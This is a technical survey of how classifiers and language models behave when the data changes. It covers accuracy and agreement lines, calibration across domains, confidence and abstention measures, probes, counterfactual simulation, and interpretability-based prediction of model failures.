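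The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, which is 1 if every point is on the line. It was 0.995 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version, and 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2. It was 0.984 for 162 models trained on satellite images and tested on images from later years.

The models lost accuracy under these shifts, but by a predictable amount. Later measurements for CIFAR-10.1 gave a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216. With these values, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar images would have 80.6% on the new images, and one with 95% would have 87.9%. More training data or a different architecture generally moved a model along the line rather than off it.

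Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple case with two classes. The inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the clouds' centres are at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A linear classifier that points in direction $\theta$ has an accuracy of

$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right).$$

Suppose the shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and moves the centres in a random direction. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly at right angles to $\theta$, so moving the centres hardly affects the accuracy. The result is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, and the deviation from it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. If $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\gamma$ is 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy before the shift has about 87.5% after it.

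The random direction has to be independent of the classifier. Pretraining on other data could violate this condition by giving a model information about the shift. Choosing the shift to defeat particular models would also violate it.

### Agreement on the line

Fitting the accuracy line requires labels for the new data, which the developer lacks. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate the line from unlabelled inputs. They measured how often pairs of networks, including pairs with different architectures, gave the same answer on familiar data and on new data. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same line.

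| New data | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
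| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

A developer can therefore fit a line to the agreement between several networks and use it to convert a network's accuracy on familiar data into an estimate for the new data. If the points don't form a line, the estimate is doubtful. In the table, agreement fitted a line poorly on two datasets, the wildlife and tissue images, and accuracy fitted poorly on the same two.

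The method doesn't require agreement between networks to equal their accuracy, or the networks to be calibrated. Even pairs of inaccurate networks lay on the line. Baek and colleagues report that their estimates were off by no more than 2 points on average for datasets where agreement follows a line, and were more accurate than those of other methods even where it doesn't.

Small differences between the agreement line and the accuracy line can matter for a single dataset. For a network with 90% accuracy on familiar data, the fitted agreement line gives an estimate of 81.4% on CIFAR-10.1, close to the 80.6% from the accuracy line. On CIFAR-10.2, the only dataset with a strong fit where the two slopes differed significantly, the agreement line gives 80.2% and the accuracy line gives 75.7%.

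Nobody has a full explanation for why the lines coincide, and they coincided only for neural networks. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers had the same accuracy line as neural networks, but their agreement didn't match it. The method therefore relies on a pattern seen in past datasets, so a strong agreement line on a new dataset makes an accuracy line likely but doesn't prove there is one.

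### Where the line breaks or reverses

The clearest failure came from the tissue images in Miller and colleagues' tests. Models with about 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance on this task, to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. Stronger data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced it a good deal. A hospital can hardly tell from a detector's published accuracy whether the detector will work on its own slides until someone tests it on them.

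The linear fit was also weak for CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, with an $R^2$ of only 0.44. In the theoretical case, the line depends on the clouds of data keeping their shape as they spread out. Ordinary Gaussian noise changes that shape because it is equally strong in every direction, while real images vary far more in some directions than in others. Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise with the same pattern of variation as the images, and $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

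Pretrained models sometimes follow a different line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images fell on the same line as models trained from scratch. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the fine-tuned networks followed a different line, which also depended on a training setting called weight decay. One possible reason for the different line is that ImageNet shows animals from more angles than the cameras in the training set do.

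Models that had never trained on CIFAR-10 also departed from the usual line relating CIFAR-10 accuracy to CIFAR-10.2 accuracy. Miller and colleagues had ImageNet classifiers choose among the CIFAR-10 classes without fine-tuning. These models lost less accuracy on the newly collected CIFAR-10.2 than other models with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy. Two versions of CLIP, a foundation model trained to match images with text, were only slightly above the line.

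More recent foundation models can also change rank under a severe shift. When Lehmann and colleagues compared satellite-image encoders under cloud, only about 70% of pairs kept their accuracy order at medium severity. All pairs would have kept it if accuracy on cloudy images had risen in a line with accuracy on clear ones. Many of the encoders had similar accuracy on clear images, but this is still a reason not to choose a model for cloudy regions by its clear-image results.

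The line can even slope downwards. Baek and colleagues cite studies that found curved and negative relationships, though they leave these cases aside. A negative relationship is easy to construct. Suppose a classifier can identify an animal from its shape with 80% accuracy, and that the background gives the right answer for 90% of familiar images but only 10% of new ones. A classifier that goes by the background for a share $u$ of the images and by shape for the rest has an accuracy of

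$$\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}} = 0.8 + 0.1u, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 0.8 - 0.7u.$$

Accuracy on new images falls by seven points for each point gained on familiar ones. A developer who picks the model with the best accuracy on familiar images would get 90% on those images and 10% on the new ones.

### Calibration across several training domains

Training data from several sources can reveal such shortcuts before the model is used on a new source. Suppose a tumour detector relies on stain colour, which gives the right answer for 90% of slides from one hospital and 60% from another. If each hospital supplied half the slides, the detector could report a confidence of 0.75 and be calibrated on the combined data, but it would be underconfident at the first hospital and overconfident at the second. A detector that relies on cell shape and is right 80% of the time at both hospitals can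 report 0.8 and be calibrated at each.

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021), by Wald and colleagues, formalises this idea by proving, in a linear setting, that a model calibrated on each of several domains is free of spurious correlations and therefore generalises to new domains. The proof also assumes that the true distributions are known, as if the developer had unlimited data. Because of these limits, the paper treats the theorem as motivation for its method and not as a full justification. In its experiments, tuning models to be calibrated on several domains significantly improved their performance on unseen ones, and calibration on validation data was a useful guide for choosing between models.

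The training domains have to differ in how accurately a spurious feature predicts the label. If the stain predicted the label correctly 90% of the time at every training hospital, a detector that used it could be calibrated at all of them and still fail at the next.

Calibration is more likely to carry over to a new domain that resembles the training domains. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) gives an upper bound on the error of a calibration method in a new domain. The bound is low if the method works well in every training domain and the new inputs are hard to distinguish from a mixture of the training inputs. It gives little assurance when the new inputs are easy to distinguish, as they may be for a hospital with an unusual scanner.

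### What unlabelled inputs cannot show

Under strong enough assumptions, a developer can calculate the accuracy on new data exactly. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of daylight pictures and 30% of night pictures, and that night pictures make up 10% of familiar data but 50% of new data. If the error rate within each group stays the same, the overall error rate rises from 7.5% to 17.5%. The developer can calculate this without labels from the new data by giving the familiar night pictures more weight.

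Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend this reweighting to cases where even the familiar labels are incomplete. A hospital, for instance, may know the outcome only for patients whom doctors chose to test. If $L$ is the loss on a familiar case and $D$ is 1 when its outcome is known and 0 otherwise, the expected loss on new data is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(X)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(X)} \cdot \frac{D}{\pi(X)} \cdot L\right].$$

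The first fraction gives more weight to cases that are common in the new data. In the second, $\pi(X)$ is the probability that a familiar case like $X$ has a known outcome, so if doctors test only half of such patients, each tested patient counts twice. On intensive-care records, an estimator based on this formula tracked the true loss better than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

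The formula requires that the same inputs lead to the same outcomes in both datasets, that the familiar data cover every kind of new case, and that testing depends only on recorded features. Ulichney and Coston point out that the data can't directly confirm the first or last condition.

An accuracy estimate based on a wrong assumption about the shift will be wrong even with unlimited data. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift, and they compare two kinds that can produce the same inputs. For example, suppose half the patients at a familiar clinic are ill, and a blood test is high for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. Then 60% of results are high, and a classifier that calls every high result "ill" is right 80% of the time. At a new clinic, 84% of results are high.

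| What changed at the new clinic | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| More patients are ill (90%), and the test works as before | 88% |
| More results are high, and each result means what it did before | 77% |

The test results look identical in both cases, so no one can work out which accuracy is correct from the results alone. A doctor who also knows why the results changed might be able to.

Without labels, a classifier's accuracy on a new dataset can be completely uncertain. Suppose that all the apes in the training pictures are in forests and all the bears are in snow, while the new pictures show apes in snow and bears in forests. The correct label could depend on the animal, or it could depend on the background, so that an ape in snow is labelled "bear". Both rules fit the training data perfectly. A classifier that has learned to recognise the animals is right on every new picture under the first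 rule and wrong on every one under the second.

The pictures are the same in both worlds, and so are the classifier's features, its confidence and its agreement with other networks. Any method that uses only the training data and the new pictures must therefore give the same estimate in both. An estimate of 50% is wrong by 50 points in each world, and any other estimate is wrong by more than that in one of them. Reweighting the training data can't help because it contains no apes in snow.

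The disagreement rate between networks can match their average error rate without showing how accurate any one network is. If half the networks go by the animal and half by the surroundings, and the two conflict in every new picture, two randomly chosen networks disagree on half the pictures on average. The average error rate is also 50%, as Jiang and colleagues' theorem predicts, whether the correct label depends on the animal or the surroundings. But the developer has to deploy one network, and each network is either right on every new picture or wrong on every one.

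A developer usually knows that the labels are supposed to name the animal, which rules out the second world. But they may not know which feature the network has learned, and they can't work it out from its accuracy on familiar pictures, because both features give the right answer on every training picture. In this example, they could find out by testing the network on a single labelled picture of an ape in snow.

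## Language models: confidence, abstention and internal signals

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from much of the web. The training data are so large, and so often unpublished, that nobody can reliably say whether a given prompt resembles them. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) therefore define distribution shift by the task. They create OOD prompts by changing details that don't affect how to solve the task, and they choose changes that make the model less accurate.

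A prompt can be unfamiliar in several ways.

- Its format may change, as when a multiple-choice question labels its options "Alfa" and "Bravo" instead of A and B.
- It may contain rare values, such as the names of ancient Chinese poets in a task that usually involves common American names.
- Evidence may be missing, as when a model has to answer a question about a video after someone has removed most of the frames.
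- The question may have no answer, like a mathematics problem that leaves out a necessary premise.

The first two are covariate shifts, because the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to find it. When evidence is missing, even the best possible model may no longer be able to find the answer. An unanswerable question is more like a meerkat shown to the ape-or-bear classifier, except that a language model isn't limited to a fixed list of labels, so it can respond that the question has no answer.

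### Measuring confidence in an answer

A language model gives each token a probability as it writes, much as a classifier gives one to each class. If the $n$ tokens of an answer have probabilities $c_1, \dots, c_n$, a common confidence score is their average logarithm:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log c_i.$$

For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is −0.51, the logarithm of 0.6. Multiplying the probabilities would give 0.36, and the product would shrink as answers got longer.

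How well token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones depends on which tokens are used. Huang and colleagues asked a model whether an item's price was within a given range. The probability of the word "yes" or "no" had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, while averaging over the first tokens of the response gave 0.793. One likely reason is that the model often explained its reasoning before answering, and this explanation may have made the "yes" or "no" that followed almost certain, even if the reasoning was wrong.

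Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. It can be used even if the developer doesn't publish token probabilities. But the number is itself generated text, and models tend to use only a few round values, which leaves many answers tied.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. A second model usually groups the answers by meaning. If $p(m)$ is the share of answers with meaning $m$, the semantic entropy is $-\sum_m p(m)\log_2 p(m)$. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times, writing "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "The capital is Canberra" twice and "Sydney" once. Treating these as four different answers gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping the first three gives 0.47 bits, which better reflects how much the answers disagree in meaning.

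The method requires several answers to each question, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten answers were "Sydney", the semantic entropy would be zero. Ensembles have the same weakness when all their members agree on a wrong label.

### Abstaining when evidence is missing

In 2020, before current language models, Kamath and colleagues studied question answering on subjects outside the training domain. According to Ortiz, they found that abstaining on answers with low softmax probabilities failed on such questions. They proposed training a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether the first one's answer is right.

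Newer models still have trouble admitting uncertainty. Ortiz cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models that handle both text and images tended to give an answer instead. Changing the prompt improved the models' self-assessments but didn't remove the miscalibration.

Ortiz's January 2026 video test of Gemini 2.0 Flash had equal numbers of questions about causes, the order of events and visible details. With the usual 15 to 18 frames per video, stated confidence was a useful basis for abstaining. Abstaining when confidence was below 0.71 lowered the error rate from 23.6% to about 9% and the expected calibration error from 0.067 to 0.018. However, the confidence values were round numbers, which made it hard to choose a coverage level. Raising the threshold from 0.83 to 0.92 cut coverage from 63.0% to 17.3%.

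When Ortiz removed about two thirds of the frames, leaving six, the model's average stated confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804. In separate runs, Ortiz asked for a single letter and measured the probability of the model's preferred option among the five available. The average probability rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence doesn't reflect how much evidence it has.

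This conclusion is too strong for stated confidence. Ortiz compares the change with a two-thirds fall, to match the loss of frames, but calibration requires confidence to match accuracy. Accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points, as the error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%, and stated confidence fell by 2.8 points. If confidence had fallen by two thirds, to about 0.28, the model would have been severely underconfident, since almost three quarters of its answers were still right.

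The token probabilities give better evidence of a problem. Ortiz also showed the model six frames from only the first or second half of each video. The last column below is average confidence minus accuracy.

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 18, whole video | 82.4% | 0.871 | 4.7 |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 0.876 | 6.3 |
| 6, first half | 77.3% | 0.861 | 8.8 |
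| 6, second half | 78.7% | 0.872 | 8.5 |

With six frames spread over the whole video, the model answered only about three fewer of the 300 questions correctly. Removing half the video led to about 11 to 15 fewer correct answers, with almost no change in confidence. The model therefore became more overconfident when it lost evidence that mattered, though a difference of four points on 300 questions is fairly uncertain.

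Ortiz illustrates the problem with a question about how a brown dog keeps a white dog down. With all the frames, the model correctly answered that the brown dog used its paws, with 1.00 confidence. With six frames, it answered wrongly with 0.70 confidence. That is still too high, but it is just below the 0.71 threshold, so the system would have abstained.

Ortiz suggests capping confidence at the level the available evidence can support. The study doesn't implement this, which would require estimating how often the best possible model could answer from the same frames. The results also come from one older model, so newer ones may behave differently.

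### Probes that predict errors

A language model's internal activations may contain signs of an error that its confidence scores miss. Activations are the numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on them. To predict whether an answer will be right, it computes

$$\Pr[\text{right}] = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $x$ contains the activations at one location, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled right and wrong answers, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model itself doesn't change.

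Huang and colleagues tested probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters, using five tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Changes to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Find which of two people a sentence names only once | Chinese names; a story followed by a question |
| PriceTag | Decide whether a price is between two bounds | £ instead of $; typing errors |
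| RAVEL | Name the country that a city is in | Japanese template; both example cities from one country |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | "Alfa" and "Bravo" as labels; an extra option stating that the answer is A |
| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter | Longer passages; a reworded request |

Each probe was trained on familiar prompts and tested on the same task with both familiar and changed prompts. Probes on the last token of the prompt had an average AUROC of 0.88 on familiar prompts, compared with 0.80 for the probability of the first answer tokens. On changed prompts, the probes lost this advantage, averaging 0.71 compared with 0.72 for the token probabilities.

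The worst result came from the IOI task, where the probe's AUROC fell from 0.822 to 0.444 when the prompt changed from a sentence to a short story with a question. Therewritten prompt left the probe slightly worse than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The probe had presumably learned a pattern that accompanied errors in the original prompts but not in the story version.

Transfer to a different dataset should be even harder, because both the subject and the task can change. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, but they say that finding internal features that carry over between tasks and datasets is still difficult, citing Orgad and colleagues (2024).

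### Counterfactual simulation

Huang and colleagues mainly propose looking for the activations that a model actually uses to solve a task. Their method, counterfactual simulation, takes part of the model's internal state from a new prompt and inserts it into prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.

1. Researchers propose a mechanism for the task, with one or more intermediate results that determine the answer.
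2. They find where the model stores each intermediate result, using familiar prompts that it answers correctly.
3. They run the model on a new prompt and copy the stored result.
4. They insert it into several of the familiar prompts and check whether the answers change as the mechanism predicts.

The second step uses an algorithm called distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in the activations that carry the intermediate result. If the rows of a matrix $Q$ contain these directions, inserting a result from a new prompt gives the activations

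$$r_{\text{inserted}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{familiar}} + Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{new}}.$$

The first term keeps the familiar prompt's values outside the chosen directions, and the second adds the new prompt's values along them. Suppose there are only two activations and the model stores the result in the first. If the familiar prompt has the activations (0.2, 5) and the new one has (0.9, −3), the insertion gives (0.9, 5).

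The algorithm adjusts $Q$ until such swaps produce the answers the mechanism predicts. Huang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 pairs of familiar prompts. Unlike a correctness probe, the method needs no examples of wrong answers, which can be rare or expensive to collect.

In the price-range task, the proposed mechanism makes two comparisons and answers "yes" only if both are true:

$$[\text{lower bound} < \text{price}] \;\text{ and }\; [\text{price} < \text{upper bound}].$$

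They found the result of the lower comparison in layers 8 to 10 and the result of the upper comparison in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the price.

Suppose the new prompt asks whether an item priced at £7 costs between £4 and £9, and the model answers "yes". If it used the proposed mechanism, it must have stored "true" for both comparisons. Inserting these results into familiar prompts should have the following effects.

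| Familiar prompt | Price above lower bound? | Price below upper bound? | Original answer | Result inserted | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 to $6, item $11 | True | False | No | Upper comparison | Yes |
| $8 to $15, item $5 | False | True | No | Lower comparison | Yes |
| $3 to $12, item $10 | True | True | Yes | Either | Yes |

If nine out of ten insertions give the expected answer, the score is 0.9. If the pound sign has disrupted the comparisons, the inserted activations may contain no clear result, and fewer insertions will give the expected answer. A low score therefore suggests that the model reached its answer in some other way, perhaps by a lucky guess or a mistake.

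The model also seems to skip the upper comparison when the price is below the lower bound, because the answer is already "no". There may then be no upper result to copy.

The method's expected answers depend on the value of an intermediate result, which Huang and colleagues allow to come from either the new prompt or the model's answer to it. Both sources have drawbacks. Working out the value from the new prompt means solving part of the task, and in the price example that already gives the correct answer. Using the model's answer avoids this, but the method can then miss a consistent mistake. Suppose a model stores "Chile" for a city in Peru and answers "Chile". Inserting the stored country into familiar prompts could make the model answer "Chile" there too, so the wrong answer would get a high score.

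Most wrong answers in the city task can't have been consistent mistakes of this kind, because counterfactual simulation still had an AUROC above 0.9 there on familiar prompts. When the model answered wrongly, it must usually have had no clearly stored country or relied on something else in the prompt.

### Results on changed prompts

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten prompt changes. Huang and colleagues report an average AUROC improvement of 13.84% over earlier baselines. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the changes.

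| Changed prompt | Probability of first tokens | Probe on last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, £ instead of $ | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, Japanese template | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, example cities from one country | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
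| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The result for longer Harry Potter passages depends on which tokens are used for comparison. The probability of the answer tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.931, higher than counterfactual simulation's 0.860. But its AUROC fell to 0.491 on the reworded request, so a developer couldn't have relied on it.

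Counterfactual simulation had the clearest advantage over first-token probabilities when the prompt was misleading. In one version of the city task, the prompt began with two example cities from the same country, which could bias the model towards repeating that country for the next city. When the examples came from Suriname instead of Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell from 89% to 72% and the AUROC of first-token probabilities fell from 0.903 to 0.693. The AUROC of counterfactual simulation hardly changed, from 0.932 to 0.931.

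Moving a correctness probe from the last prompt token to the location of the intermediate result raised its average AUROC on changed prompts from 0.71 to 0.78. The probe worked the same way in both places, so the gain came from the activations it used. For MMLU and UnlearnHP, the intermediate result was already at the last token, and the move made almost no difference.

A feature can causally affect a model's answer without being useful for predicting errors. Some early-layer activations strongly affected the answers but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not its final answer is right.

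They also tested value probing, which needs less computation because it avoids running the model on many altered prompts. It trains a linear classifier to read the intermediate result (such as "true" or "false" for a price comparison) from its location in the model, and uses the probability of the more likely value as the trust score. Its average AUROC on changed prompts was about 0.75, only slightly better than the 0.72 for token probabilities.

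Value probing should give low scores to activations near the boundary between two values. Huang and colleagues also expect low scores for activations outside the region that the familiar values occupy. This second prediction is less certain, because a linear classifier with two values becomes more confident as an input moves away from the boundary, even if no training example is nearby. It could be overconfident on unfamiliar activations, as a softmax classifier can be on unfamiliar images.

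### The need for a known mechanism

Both methods require researchers to have some idea of how the model solves the task. For PriceTag and IOI, earlier research had identified the mechanism. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues knew only how models choose between labelled options, not how they solve problems in law or algebra. On familiar MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.785, compared with 0.810 for token probabilities.

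This limits the method's practical value. When researchers know the full mechanism, as with price ranges, a short program can usually give the right answer without a language model, but when they don't, as with exam questions, the method can check only part of the process. It might be most useful for tasks that have a repeated structure but that no simple program can do, such as filling in medical records with references to source data. Huang and colleagues suggest this use but don't test it.

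An answer's wording can also be a problem. With £ instead of $, comparing the first tokens of the responses gave an AUROC of only 0.624. The 0.856 in the table required a rule for finding "yes" or "no" in the model's text. Developers would need similar rules for other tasks with free-form answers.

The evidence also comes mainly from one fairly small model. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on familiar city prompts with a 13-billion-parameter model and got an AUROC of 0.877. They didn't run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because it required too much computation. Developers also need access to a model's activations, which companies often don't provide.

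### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Accuracy on familiar data can't always show which rule a network has learned, as in the example of apes in forests and bears in snow. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's internal state can reveal the rule before anyone gives the model an input on which the possible rules give different answers.

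They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify sequences of brackets. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a sequence of length $n$. Two rules could explain the training labels:

$$\text{equal count: } o(n) = c(n), \qquad \text{nesting: } o(n) = c(n) \text{ and } o(j) \ge c(j) \text{ for every } j.$$

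| Sequence | Equal count | Nesting | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Yes |
| `(()` | False | False | Yes |
| `))((` | True | False | No |

The training data contained only sequences on which the rules agreed. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar sequences, but their answers on sequences like `))((` varied widely. Sixty-six models labelled every such sequence "true", as the equal-count rule requires, while others mostly followed the nesting rule. Another 18, all with a single layer, labelled a sequence "true" if it began with an opening bracket. They didn't use this rule on familiar data, where it would have caused many errors. A model can therefore use a different rule when its inputs change.

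To predict these differences, the researchers looked at attention, which a Transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. Some heads distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. The nesting rule depends on exactly these positions, so the researchers expected models with such heads to follow it.

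Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those that had such a head on familiar data labelled more than half of the new sequences according to the nesting rule. But 32% of the models that followed the rule this often had no such head, so the method missed them.

The researchers also tested the predictor on models they hadn't used to fit it. The table gives the AUROC for identifying models that followed the nesting rule. "New settings" means that none of the models used to fit the predictor had both the same number of layers and the same weight decay (a training setting that discourages large weights) as the tested model.

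| Predictor | Random models held out | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the attention pattern | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In familiar settings, knowing how a model had been trained was more useful than examining its attention patterns. The attention patterns helped in new settings, which are closer to what a developer faces with a new model. General statistics, such as how widely each head spread its attention, did slightly better than the pattern the researchers had chosen for its meaning. These results support using internal signals, but they don't show that understanding the mechanism improves the predictions.

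In a second experiment, 79 models turned English statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" An attention head that focused on the main clause's auxiliary predicted that a model would follow the second rule, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85.

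That precision is only modestly above the base rate. Fifty-nine of the 79 models had such a head, which implies that about 67% of all the models mostly followed the main-clause rule, compared with 76% of those with the head. The AUROC on held-out models was also 0.76.

### Patterns that predict but don't cause

Huang and colleagues found that activations with a causal role were the best predictors of errors. The bracket experiments show that a pattern can also predict behaviour without causing it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues ablated every head's attention by replacing it with equal weights on all earlier tokens, and measured how the models' answers changed.

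Two kinds of attention head were similarly linked to the nesting rule, but removing their attention patterns had opposite effects. The first kind always attended to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, and removing this pattern made models follow the rule less often, as expected. The second kind attended to those positions only if the whole sequence ended with too many closing brackets. Removing this pattern made models follow the rule more often, so these heads had been reducing the behaviour they predicted. In the question experiment, ablating the relevant heads made almost no difference.

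Ablating a head lowered accuracy on familiar bracket sequences by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed the answers to new sequences substantially. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, so a researcher who tested a head only on familiar data might have concluded that it didn't matter. The models may have several ways of solving familiar cases, some of which fail on new ones.

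This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' results, because the two studies predict different things. Counterfactual simulation predicts whether one model will answer a particular prompt correctly. The attention patterns predict which general rule a model will follow, based on associations across many models. A pattern can be a useful sign of that rule even if it is only a by-product of learning it. However, finding the association requires many comparable models. The bracket models were small enough for this, with at most about 150,000 parameters, but training hundreds of copies of a leading language model would not be feasible.

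### Objections and current tests

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper by Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), argues that explanations of a model's internal state can become part of how developers evaluate it. For this, the explanations must be falsifiable, meaning some test could prove them wrong; reproducible, meaning they hold across repeated analyses and altered inputs; and predictive, meaning they can reveal problems before those problems appear in the model's answers.

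They doubt that many current explanations meet these standards. Changing a supposed feature often affects several behaviours at once, the same change may have different effects on similar inputs, and several features may explain one behaviour equally well. They cite a feature that controlled a model's refusals on chat-formatted prompts but didn't carry over when researchers looked for it in ordinary web text. Counterfactual simulation could fail in the same way if the location found on familiar prompts has a different role in unfamiliar ones.

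Lee and colleagues give an example of how familiar data can hide what a neuron represents. In their example, every man in a set of sentences is a doctor and every doctor is a man, so a neuron that is active for all of them could represent either "doctor" or "male". A translation model that uses this neuron to choose a masculine word is assuming a person's gender from their profession only if the neuron represents "doctor". To find out which it represents, researchers need sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs.

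*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition now testing whether internal signals can predict failures on much harder problems. Each entry receives a mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right after the change. A case counts as not robust if the model fails on most of the altered versions, and the organisers leave out unclear cases.

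The planned data are 180 olympiad-level problems, 30 of which remain private for the final test. With at least eight models, this gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. For each problem, mathematicians write a short program that calculates the answer from the numbers in the question, so the organisers can change the numbers and still know the correct answer. Other changes include rewording the problem, adding irrelevant information, introducing typos and removing a premise so that the problem has no solution.

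They give examples from early tests in which such changes greatly reduced accuracy. Each row is for a single problem.

| Model | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Rewording | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Changes designed by experts | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | No solution | 100% | 10% |

These are selected examples, so they show that failures occur but not how often. All the figures are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each model may have made only about ten attempts. If so, Gemini-3.1 Pro fell from six correct attempts to three, which could easily be chance, but the drop for Qwen3.5 is much too large to be chance.

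The organisers have tested two simple baselines on an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, in a task where guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the last input token was 58% accurate, and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was 69% accurate, with reported variations of ±7.5 and ±10 points. The confidence scores seem more useful than the probe, but the ranges overlap. Neither baseline uses a known mechanism, and no one has yet identified one for problems this hard.

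Entries may also use token probabilities and other signals from a model's outputs, so a winning method may reveal little about the model's internal mechanisms. Štefánik and colleagues expect that behaviour on the original problem alone will usually not be enough to identify fragile solutions, but they acknowledge that this is an assumption. If it is wrong, developers will have a simpler way to predict failures.

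A developer who has a program for generating altered problems can test the model on them directly, which is more reliable than predicting the result from its activations. Internal signals would be more valuable for problems without such a program, but the AIMO Interpretability Challenge can't measure this because it relies on such programs to produce its labels. According to its website, submissions close on 25 October 2026 and a workshop follows on 11 December.
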